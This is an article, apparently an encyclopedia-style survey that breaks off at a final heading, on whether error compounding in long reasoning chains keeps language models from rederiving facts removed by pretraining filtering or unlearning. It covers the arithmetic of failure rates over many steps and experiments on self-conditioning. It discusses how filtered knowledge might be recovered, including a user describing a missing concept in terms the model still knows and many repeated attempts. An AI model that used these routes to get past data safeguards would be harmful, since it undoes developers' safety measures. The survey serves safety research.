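# Error compounding in long chains of scientific derivation by language models

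## The argument that long derivations protect filtered facts

Error compounding is the build-up of mistakes over a chain of reasoning. If every step has some chance of going wrong, a longer chain is less likely to be free of errors, and a long enough chain almost always contains one. In AI safety, this gives some reason to hope that developers can keep a language model from knowing a dangerous fact by removing the text that states it from the training data. The model might still derive the fact from everything else it has learned, but if the derivation takes many steps and the model sometimes makes mistakes, it may rarely succeed.

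A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network goes through a vast collection of documents and predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from those before it. After each error, training slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Predicting well requires grammar, facts and patterns of argument, so the weights come to encode all of these, though not as entries that anyone could find and delete. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) states that a model's capabilities "directly distill their training corpora".

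A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out between a question and its answer. Each new line joins the context, the text from which the model predicts what comes next, so later inferences can build on earlier ones. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, can therefore attempt derivations that would not fit into a single prediction. From here on, a step means one inference that takes a derivation from one state to the next. Anyone who counts steps has to state how large a step is, because "solve the quadratic" could be one step or six.

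### What filtering removes and what it leaves

Pretraining data filtering means removing documents or tokens on a chosen subject before training starts. Most leading AI companies do some of it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic version from the AI company Anthropic. A small language model trained to classify text scores every document for harmfulness. The developers discard documents that score above a threshold and train a new model from scratch on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more of the target material but also more harmless chemistry and biology.

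Running a classifier on every document takes a lot of computation, so in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first had a program search each document for terms on a blocklist. The program sent only documents with at least two of those terms to the classifier. The word search alone cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents, and the classifier stage used less than 1% as much computation as training.

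Filters miss some unwanted text and remove some harmless text. Unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents, which is the argument for filtering individual tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling as the main difficulty, because it is hard to judge accurately which documents are on the subject at that scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering can lower the quality of the whole dataset.

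Even a filter that made no mistakes would leave some information behind. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) explains why by distinguishing observed information, which one can point to in the training data, from latent information, which a model learns from patterns across the data. Filtering acts directly only on observed information. If developers deleted every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrained an image model from scratch, the new model might still draw something very like Spiderman using what it learned from other pictures. Deleting comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human figure as well might prevent this, but it would also remove an enormous amount that nobody meant to remove.

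A filtered fact is one whose statements the developers removed from the training data. Retained knowledge is what the model still learns from the remaining data.

### Recall, lookup and derivation

A model that gives a correct answer may have recalled it, looked it up or derived it. In recall, the training data stated the fact and the weights reproduce it. In lookup, the fact is in the context because a user pasted it there or a search tool fetched it. O'Brien and colleagues separate recall from lookup with a closed-book test, which gives the model only the question, and an open-book test, which adds a passage containing the answer. Filtering the training data is meant to prevent recall, but it doesn't prevent lookup, because the context supplies the missing text. In derivation, neither the weights nor the context contain the fact, and the model infers it from what they do contain.

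Recall and derivation are hard to tell apart, even for the one doing the deriving. Yudkowsky (2007) offered a test of understanding in *Truly Part Of You*: "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?" One reader replied that, when their daughter asked how to solve a polynomial equation, they started from scratch and arrived at the quadratic formula, but could not say how far faint memories had guided the work. The same doubt applies to any model that seems to derive a fact that an imperfect filter was meant to remove.

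*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes an experiment to settle such doubts. It uses unlearning, which alters a model after training, whereas filtering alters the data beforehand. The experimenter makes a model unlearn a known result and everything that leads to it, supplies only permitted axioms and tools, and has an independent program check what the model produces. One candidate is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text. Hidden test cases would show whether the model had reinvented a working method. Yang intends the experiment to measure scientific creativity, but each success would also suggest that a model can rederive facts a developer has filtered out.

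### Derivation distance

The derivation distance of a filtered fact is the fewest steps, of a stated size, needed to derive it from retained knowledge. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) supplies most of the formal groundwork. It represents a model's knowledge as a set of facts $K$ and adds a set of rules $R$. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ contains $K$ and everything that can be derived from it by applying the rules repeatedly. Unlearning that removes a set of facts $U$ has "deeply" removed the fact $k$ only when $k$ lies outside $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$.

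Their example is an invented family. A model loses the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross but keeps the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. The lost fact can be inferred from these two in one step, so at least one of them has to be deleted as well. Deleting either is enough, so there is no single correct set of facts to delete.

Closure only gives a yes or a no. To get a distance, count the inferences in each possible derivation $D$ and take the smallest count:

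$$d(k) = \min \{\, |D| : D \text{ derives } k \text{ from } K \setminus U \,\}$$

The count includes inferences on side branches, because an error in any of them can make the result wrong. A fact still in the weights has distance 0, and Camila's child has distance 1. A contingent fact, one that retained knowledge does not settle, has no finite distance. Another of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of the word for "desk" in a foreign language, which nobody can derive from anything but the word itself. People who hope that long derivations will protect a filtered fact require less than Wu and colleagues do, because they allow the fact to stay inside the closure if its distance is large.

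How far depends on how much neighbouring knowledge the filter takes. Consider Kepler's third law, by which the square of a planet's orbital period grows as the cube of its distance from the Sun, and let one step be one line of a textbook derivation. If a filter removes every statement of the law and leaves the rest of physics alone, the way back for a circular orbit is three lines:

1. Set the Sun's pull equal to the force that circular motion requires: $GMm/r^2 = mv^2/r$.
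2. Write the speed as circumference over period: $v = 2\pi r/T$.
3. Substitute and solve: $T^2 = (4\pi^2/GM)\,r^3$.

If the filter also removes the formula $v^2/r$ for the acceleration of a body moving in a circle, the derivation has to rebuild it from the geometry of a turning velocity. This adds perhaps three lines, bringing the distance to about six. If the filter removes the inverse-square law of gravity as well, this derivation no longer works.

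But the distance to a filtered fact is the length of its shortest derivation, and Kepler's third law can also be derived from a table of planetary orbits. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to go round. The cube of 5.2 and the square of 11.86 are both about 141. If a table of such figures stays in the training data, the law can be derived in a few steps, however much mechanics the filter removes. If the filter removes the table too, finding the law requires new observations of the planets.

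So a filter meant to leave only long derivations of a result has to find every short one. Yang calls the full target the "forget-closure": direct statements of the result, paraphrases, the lemmas that entail it, roundabout chains of reasoning, and equivalent formulations. Much of this material has other uses. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a cat is defined as anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. A developer can delete the concept of a tiger, but has to keep "big" and "striped" or the model loses zebras as well. The model therefore still has all the concepts that define a tiger, even if tigers were never in its training data.

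Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, search a model for supporting paths, chains of facts that jointly imply the target. (For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley must be siblings if Arthur is the father of both.) They then solve an optimisation problem to choose which facts to remove so that every path they found is broken. They measure a path's strength by the model's confidence in its weakest fact, so a chain of fifty facts counts as much as a chain of two if the model is equally confident in the weakest fact of each. Their search stops at a maximum length, but within that limit a long path protects the target no better than a short one under this measure, contrary to the argument from error compounding.

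### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The filtered fact is absent from the model's weights.
2. The shortest derivation of the fact from retained knowledge takes $n$ steps.
3. Each step fails at some fixed rate, independently of the others.
4. Nothing repairs an error once it has happened.
5. More attempts do not help enough to make up for the low chance of success in each.

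Therefore, for large $n$, the model has almost no chance of deriving the fact, even though it follows from what the model has learned. The argument does not show that the derivation is impossible. *How error rates multiply over steps* gives the arithmetic.

Premise 1, that the fact is absent from the weights, is the one developers work on directly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest it might be achievable because precise scientific knowledge "arises only from a small subset of training documents", whereas a habit such as writing toxic text needs no precise knowledge. The premise could fail if the filter misses some documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) raises the possibility that a model could also piece a censored fact together during training, from hints scattered over many documents. Its harmless example is a set of documents that each give the distance from an unnamed "City 50337" to some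 known city. Together they identify the city as Paris, though no single document does. If training can do this, the fact gets into the weights without a written chain of thought in which errors could occur, and the other four premises do not apply. *Whether models reach removed facts by inference* covers the experiments.

The number of steps (premise 2) depends on the size of a step as well as on the fact being derived (see *What counts as a step in a scientific derivation*). It also leaves out the search for the route. Kepler had Tycho Brahe's observations for well over a decade before he spotted the third law in 1618, although checking the pattern takes a few lines once somebody has seen it. This favours the argument, since a model that has to search for the route will take wrong turns that are not included in $n$. However, a user who already knows part of the answer can shorten the route.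 Shumailov and colleagues use "ununlearning" for cases where someone describes the missing concept in terms that the model still has. For example, a model with no concept of tigers can reason about them if a user describes a big striped cat.

Premise 3, that the failure rate is fixed and independent, combines two assumptions. The first is that the rate is the same at every step. It might instead rise as the chain grows, even when every earlier step is correct, in which case long chains would fail more often than a rate measured on short ones predicts. Or nearly all the risk might lie in a few hard steps, in which case the length of the chain would matter much less than what those steps are. The second assumption is that one error does not make the next more likely. If it does, the additional errors make the chain harder to repair, though it had already failed at the first error. *Whether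 the error rate stays constant along a chain* and *Why accuracy falls as problems get deeper* cover the evidence.

Of the five premises, the absence of repair (premise 4) is probably the easiest to challenge. Someone who substitutes a solution back into the original equation can catch an error that would otherwise have ruined every later step. *Finding and repairing errors* covers how well models make equivalent checks.

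A small chance of success per attempt gives little protection against further attempts (premise 5) if each one takes little effort. The protection then depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer, since a thousand attempts with no way to check them leave a thousand candidates. For Kepler's law, checking against one row of an almanac would rule out nearly all the wrong candidates, but checking other facts requires a laboratory. *How many steps put a fact out of reach* combines the number of steps with the number of attempts.

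### The claim that whatever people discovered can be derived again

The usual reply is that people once worked these facts out with no text that stated the answer, and they made plenty of mistakes. Fallible reasoners can therefore derive these facts, and a capable enough reasoner could do so again.

*That Alien Message*, a thought experiment in the form of a story, takes the idea further. Flickering stars send Earth 4,194,304 bits of data and then stop. Physicists and cryptographers study the data for years and build theories of the universe it came from. The story suggests that ordinary reasoners extract only a small part of what their evidence implies, and a language model has far more than four million bits of evidence.

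The reply is strong evidence that routes to the filtered facts exist, but weaker evidence that a model can follow one by reasoning alone. Discoverers ran experiments whenever reasoning could not take them further. They also had colleagues to catch their errors, and many others who tried and failed have been forgotten. History is therefore evidence mainly against the premises about repair and repeated attempts. It is much less informative about whether a single unaided chain of inferences would be correct. A model with instruments, checkers and a large budget is in a very different position from one that works from memory.

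The model does have an advantage over the original discoverers. Its retained knowledge includes most of what science has learned since, and it can infer from a question about a filtered fact that there is something to find. Animal breeders had no such hint. Another of Yudkowsky's readers wondered why they went almost 10,000 years without arriving at the theory of evolution, even though they had the makings of it in front of them, until two people did so independently.

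## How error rates multiply over steps

To derive a filtered fact in $n$ steps with no repair, a model has to get every step right. The chance of this is the chance that the first step is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on:

$$P(\text{no error in } n \text{ steps}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

If $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ is correct when every earlier step is correct, then the chance that all $n$ steps are correct is the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. If the per-step accuracy is the same $p$ at every step, this product is $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, a model gets through 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

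The errors don't have to be independent, as long as $p$ refers to chains that are correct so far. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to bound the reliability of a model that checks each intermediate result, and notes that the chain rule of probability gives the product "without independence between steps".

Independence does matter if $p$ is an average over problems of different difficulty. Suppose a model's per-step accuracy is 0.999 on half of a set of problems and 0.9 on the other half. The average is about 0.95, and $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.6%, which badly underestimates how often the model completes 100 steps. It would do so on 90% of the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones, for a true success rate of about 45%.

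### From accuracy to horizon length

The horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free chain falls to a chosen level $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state this as their first proposition in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They assume that a model's accuracy is the same at every step and independent of the other steps, and that the model never corrects itself. The table applies the proposition to three levels of success.

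| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 1% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 105 | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 1,054 | 6,931 | 46,049 |

Each row is about ten times the one above because the error rate $e = 1 - p$ is ten times smaller. When $e$ is small, $\ln p$ is close to $-e$, so the 50% horizon is roughly $0.69/e$. The same gain in accuracy therefore adds many more steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than one step to the 50% horizon, whereas going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about 35. In general, the gain in steps per unit of accuracy is about $0.69/(1-p)^2$.

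Sinha and colleagues argue from this that single-step tests understate progress. To double its 50% horizon from 64 steps to 128, a model has to raise its step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%. Doubling the horizon again, to 256 steps, requires only 99.7%. Gains in step accuracy would therefore shrink even while the horizon grew exponentially.

A small increase in per-step accuracy $p$ can remove most of the protection that a long derivation gives a filtered fact. At a distance of 500 steps, a model with $p = 0.99$ succeeds about 0.7% of the time, while a model with $p = 0.999$ succeeds 61% of the time. The two models would look almost the same on a short test.

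It is also hard to measure $p$ well enough to tell which case applies. A model with $p = 0.97$ has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100 test steps without an error, so a perfect score on 100 steps does not rule out a 50% horizon as short as about 23 steps.

### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

The formula is best known from an argument against language models in general. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they build on their own output one token at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun (2024), a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University, called such models "doomed". He pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. LeCun wrote on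 his slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The argument assumes that the error rate is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that a model that leaves the tree of correct answers never returns. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. A slide from a seminar at New York University, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the words "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Independence is probably the least important of the three assumptions, because LeCun defines $e$ as the chance of leaving the set of correct answers, and if that chance is constant, the chain rule gives the same product without independence.

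*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a LessWrong post, quotes a commenter called Razied on why a model would never recover from a mistake. Razied explains that a model learns to continue text people wrote, so once it makes a mistake no person would make, it has to continue a kind of text it has never seen. In a chess commentary, for instance, it might write that the queen was captured when she wasn't, then treat the capture as real, and its later moves would make less and less sense. Razied adds that halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length of a coherent text. Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same arithmetic, because a horizon that keeps doubling soon becomes very long.

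Another commenter replied that models clearly do recover from errors. A model that works through a problem in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Razied accepted this for factual errors but defended a second claim, that a model's text becomes exponentially less probable as a sample of human writing as it gets longer. That seems true but mostly irrelevant to derivations, since there are many ways to write a correct one and it doesn't have to resemble what a person would have written.

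Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, puts the objection most clearly. The algebra is sound, but it may describe the wrong system. It fits a model that writes straight through to the end with nothing to stop it. Many systems pair the model with a checker, such as a proof assistant that rejects invalid steps, and let it go back and try again. Miranda proposes fitting two curves to measured success rates at different lengths, one for errors that are permanent and one for errors that the system can recover from. If the second fits better, LeCun's formula is "false as a model of the system we actually run". Miranda gives no measurements, so this is a proposal for settling the question and not yet an answer to it. (*Finding and repairing errors* covers models of recovery.)

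### Do accuracies multiply in practice?

A direct test is to join tasks together and see whether the success rates multiply. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose that an ideal reasoning model's accuracy should fall as $\exp(-\lambda \kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the fewest elementary operations that solve the problem and $\lambda$ depends on the model. This equals $p^n$ with $n = \kappa$ and $\lambda = -\ln p$. Nobody can compute $\kappa$ in general, because that would require searching every possible solution for the shortest, so they test a consequence of the law instead. If a model answers one question correctly 80% of the time and an unrelated one 70% of the time, it should get both right 56% of the time when the two are joined.

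Researchers paired 500 mathematics problems from different subjects to make 250 double questions. For most of the reasoning models they tested, accuracy on the double questions did not match the product of the accuracies on the separate problems. DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered a question about squaring correctly 38% of the time, but when that question was joined to one about a sum, it got both right 50% of the time. Multiplying the two separate accuracies could not have given more than 38%.

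Accuracy on longer chains can also fall much less than simple multiplication predicts. *CodeWalk* (2026) includes a test in which models work out how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. The program has up to ten stages, each feeding its output to the next, so a mistake about one stage can spoil the analysis of every later one. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 68.8% on one stage and 35.0% on ten, while Kimi-K3 scored 63.8% and 38.8%. Raising the one-stage scores to the tenth power predicts ten-stage scores of about 2% and 1%.

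So the one-stage score is a poor estimate of $p$ here. The decline corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 93% to 95% for each added stage. The averaging problem described above may explain the difference, with some programs easy at every length and others hard even with one stage. Some mistakes may also leave the answer unchanged, because the slowest stage often determines the running time of the whole program.

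A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 53.8% accuracy on one-stage tasks to 3.8% on two-stage tasks, but nearly all the failures were timeouts, in which the model reached its limit before giving any answer. A drop in accuracy on longer tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that errors are multiplying.

### Tokens are not steps

LeCun counts tokens, whereas the argument about filtered facts counts inferences. Using the same error rate for both gives very different results. A derivation of 100 lines, with 30 tokens per line, has a 37% chance of being entirely correct if each line is correct with probability 0.99, but a chance of about one in twelve trillion if that probability applies to each token.

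A per-step accuracy has to come with a step size. If we count each of $n$ steps with accuracy $p$ as two, the predicted success rate of the chain must stay the same. Each half-step must then have accuracy $\sqrt{p}$, since $(\sqrt{p})^{2n} = p^n$. For example, a three-line derivation of Kepler's third law succeeds 97% of the time at an accuracy of 0.99 per line. If we count it as six half-lines, we have to use 0.995 for each, because using 0.99 would wrongly lower the predicted success rate to 94%. Recounting doesn't change $-n \ln p$, which for small error rates is close to the expected number of errors in the whole chain.

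Splitting a step can change more than the step count, because actually working in smaller pieces can affect a model's accuracy, for better or worse. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 words, then supplied words over a series of turns and asked for the running total. They varied the number of words per turn but kept the total number of additions the same. No step size was best for both Qwen3 32B and Gemma3 12B. Qwen3 32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3 12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn and failed badly in between.

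The same experiments show that one cannot estimate a step's accuracy by measuring its parts separately and multiplying the results. The models were nearly perfect at looking up a word's number and at adding two numbers, but they made more mistakes when they had to do both and keep track of the total. Much of the difficulty was carrying the total forward, which neither separate test required. High scores on individual lines of algebra could therefore overstate how well a model manages a scientific derivation in which it must also remember what it has already established.

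Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) make a theoretical case for small steps in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* They treat an answer as a choice among $N$ possibilities and argue that the error grows in proportion to $N^{2/d}$, where $d$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. A chain of thought replaces one large choice with several small ones, and the total error is at most the sum of the errors in the small choices.

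Suppose there are 4,096 possible answers and $d = 3$. In arbitrary units, the bound on the error then comes out as follows:

- one choice among 4,096: 256
- two choices among 64: 32
- four choices among 8: 16
- six choices among 4: 15
- twelve choices between 2: 19

Making the steps smaller improves reliability a lot at first, then slightly, and eventually reduces it. The best number of options per choice is $e^{d/2}$ (where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms), or about 4.5 in this case. If this is right, a longer chain can be more reliable than a shorter one that reaches the same answer, whereas the formula $p^n$ with $p$ held fixed implies that longer chains are less reliable.

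The direct evidence is for single choices. Nadgir and colleagues found that when categories were meaningful groups, an image classifier's error grew with the number of categories roughly as they predicted, but it hardly changed when the groups were random. It is an open question whether the choices in a scientific derivation are more like the meaningful groups or the random ones.

### A few tokens that carry most of the risk

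If most tokens are nearly certain, counting all of them is a mistake in the first place. After "the square of the orbital", the word "period" involves little risk. Choosing which law to apply involves much more. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this into a model with two error rates. Of $n$ tokens, $k$ are key tokens, which depend on distant context or on outside knowledge, and the others follow from grammar and the text nearby:

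$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k \, (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They assume that $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero as context builds up, so only the first factor remains. The chance of a correct text then depends on how fast $k$ grows with $n$. The table shows this chance when key tokens have a 1% error rate and the others are always correct.

| Number of key tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
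| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every token | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 9% of tokens | 91% | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Square root of $n$ | 90% | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| Never more than 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect something like the last two rows, or logarithmic growth, under which the probability of success would fall only as a power of $n$. They argue that even a book-length text draws on a limited body of knowledge and requires a limited number of critical decisions.

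Only the 9% figure here comes from direct measurement. In earlier work, Fang and colleagues found that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. A model's accuracy in predicting those tokens closely tracked its performance on long tasks, while its accuracy on the others hardly mattered. This is good evidence that some tokens matter much more than others, but not that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. If $k$ is a constant 9% of $n$, as in the second row of the table, decay is still exponential and the horizon is only eleven times as long.

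Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and describe their decay curves as arguments from supporting evidence. The result is also sensitive to $e_{\text{non}}$. If it levels off at one in ten thousand instead of approaching zero, the success rate again decays exponentially, and errors on ordinary tokens alone reduce it to about 37% by 10,000 tokens.

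For filtered facts, the two-rate model weakens the original argument less than its title suggests. It replaces $n$ tokens with $k$ decisions, but an argument based on the number of inferences already uses something close to the number of decisions. Adding explanation lengthens a text but adds few key tokens. If a fact is further from retained knowledge because it takes more real inferences to reach, however, $k$ presumably grows with the distance. The model is therefore a strong reply to LeCun's version of the argument but a much weaker one to the version with a large derivation distance.

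*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives mathematical limits on accumulated error, based on how strongly the parts of an output depend on one another. If each part depends mainly on its neighbours, as Majumdar suggests is true of code, the accumulated error has an upper limit. If distant parts depend on each other, it has a lower limit instead. A derivation whose last steps rely on an early result seems to belong in the second category, though Majumdar's example of that category is creative writing.

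### Errors that snowball

Unlike the two-rate model, which makes long chains look safer than $p^n$ does, the "snowball error" model in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (Gan, Liao and Liu, 2025) makes them look far worse, because each step is harder than the one before even when there has been no mistake. The paper distinguishes the reasoning steps a model carries out internally from the sentences it writes down. Each sentence captures its step imperfectly, and the lost information adds up. The paper uses Fano's inequality, a standard result from information theory, to derive a minimum error rate at each step from the average loss over the earlier ones.

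That derivation assumes that the written sentences share less and less information with the underlying steps as the chain goes on. Even then, the minimum error rate rises only if the accumulated loss grows faster than linearly with the number of steps. If every step loses the same amount of information, the average loss per step stays constant, and so does the minimum error rate.

To get an actual success rate, Gan and colleagues add a second assumption. They propose that the chance of a correct step, given a correct previous one, is $\lambda e^{-l}$ at step $l$, capped at 1, where $e$ is again the base of natural logarithms and $\lambda$ reflects the model's ability and how strict the standard of correctness is. Multiplying over $L$ steps gives a bound with $L^2$ in the exponent:

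$$P(\text{all } L \text{ steps correct}) \le \lambda^L e^{-L(L+1)/2}$$

Under the snowball model, accuracy collapses within a few steps. If $\lambda$ is set so that a model is perfect for its first ten steps, the chance that the chain is still correct is 37% after step 11, 5% after step 12 and about 0.2% after step 13. Improving the model would barely help, since a tenfold increase in $\lambda$ delays the collapse by only two or three steps, whereas a tenfold reduction in a constant error rate makes the horizon ten times as long. If the snowball model were accurate, a modest derivation distance would protect a filtered fact for a long time.

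The measurements fall well short of showing this. Gan and colleagues had several language models answer school mathematics problems ten times each. They estimated how much information the answers shared with reworded reference solutions, using a statistical proxy for the quantity in their theory. Shared information per token fell almost exponentially as the average answer got longer, and quality scores fell too. The pattern held in models with up to 32 billion parameters and among problems of similar difficulty.

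But these studies compare short answers with long ones. They do not measure the accuracy of the twelfth step when the first eleven are correct, which is what the formula describes. A model may also write more when a problem is difficult for it, so the errors could be causing the length. Gan and colleagues call the exponential form a hypothesis made for convenience. In an appendix they replace it with a weaker one, that accuracy falls steadily towards zero with depth, but this is also an assumption.

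Some data do fit a milder kind of growth. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks stays nearly perfect up to some length and then collapses faster than $p^n$ predicts. The fitted error rate rises by 0.3% to 10% for each added step. Part of this rise could come from length itself and part from earlier mistakes, and *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds that the correctness of the earlier text matters more. Only the part that comes from length lowers the chance of an error-free chain. The section *Whether the error rate stays constant along a chain* covers the experiments that separate the two.

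## Whether the error rate stays constant along a chain

Using $p^n$ with a single value of $p$ assumes that a model that has made no mistakes so far is as accurate at step 500 as at step 1. Experiments that check every step of an artificial task mostly suggest that accuracy falls at later steps. Data on how often AI agents finish realistic tasks of different lengths seem to suggest instead that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has gotten through the early part of a task. For a derivation of several hundred steps, this difference could decide whether the derivation's length protects a filtered fact at all.

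### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues built the running-sum task described earlier to test only execution. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task requires, and the words the user names give the plan, which the model only has to carry out. In the simplest version, the user names one word per turn.

Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were told to answer without writing any reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Even for the best model, Qwen3 32B, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect accuracy on the first turn.

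The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counts as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, so one early mistake doesn't make every later turn wrong. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even though first-turn accuracy was already almost perfect.

### Self-conditioning

The decline in accuracy might come from the length of the conversation or from the model's own mistakes earlier in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any remaining decline must come from length.

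Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the history was fully correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors once its own earlier errors are in its context. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the experimenters added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the likely continuation of a text will tend to continue an error-filled text with more errors. Razied made a stronger version of this claim about chess commentaries.

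Only the decline in accuracy that comes from length lowers the chance of an error-free chain, and in the largest models it was slight over 100 turns. Self-conditioning matters for repair, because a model becomes less reliable once it has made an error that it needs to correct.

Other experiments support the effect. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* also altered models' earlier answers. The correctness of the whole earlier text affected later accuracy roughly twice as much as the correctness of the last ten statements, so models were not just copying their latest mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) did find some literal copying in six small models that call software tools. Seeing a failed call and its error message made all six more likely to write the same call again. They reproduced it token for token 19% of the time, compared with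 0% before the failure.

Evidence from ordinary agent runs is harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system in which GPT-4 edited code. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Failed edits are presumably more common on hard problems, so difficulty could explain part of the gap. The experiments with artificially inserted errors avoid this problem, but *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that they had no environment. An agent's mistake usually remains in the files it changed as well as in the transcript. This limitation matters less for a derivation, which exists only as text.

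Thinking removed the effect in the running-sum task. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 was the same whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have weakened its tendency to continue a text in the way it began. The experimenters also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh at each turn. The reasoning did not refer to earlier totals, which suggests that the models recomputed the sum from the words. A model could likewise restart a derivation from its premises, but each restart would be as long as the chain so far.

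Written reasoning did not always help. Gemma3 models that were prompted to think step by step, but not specially trained to, were still more likely to make errors when their earlier errors were in the context. Deleting all but the most recent turns did help, but only because the latest total summarises everything before it. Few derivations have such a summary, since a late line may depend on a result from the first page.

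It is also unclear how far immunity extends beyond sums. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave models spatial reasoning problems after their earlier turns had included two wrong answers. GPT-4.1's normal solve rate on a problem hardly predicted its solve rate after the wrong answers (a rank correlation of 0.13). The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73).

### Thousands of steps in one answer

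Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested could add no more than about six. Models that reasoned first could add far more. The last column of the table below gives the constant error rate that would produce each result.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Equivalent error rate per step |
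| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These are 2025 models, so the best models at the end of 2026 can presumably do more. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, its 50% horizon was about 6,800 additions.

Addition is an easy step, however, and a sum isn't really a chain, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2×2 matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices. Reasoning again substantially raised the number of matrices they could multiply, which suggests that its benefit isn't limited to sums.

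### Accuracy that holds and then falls

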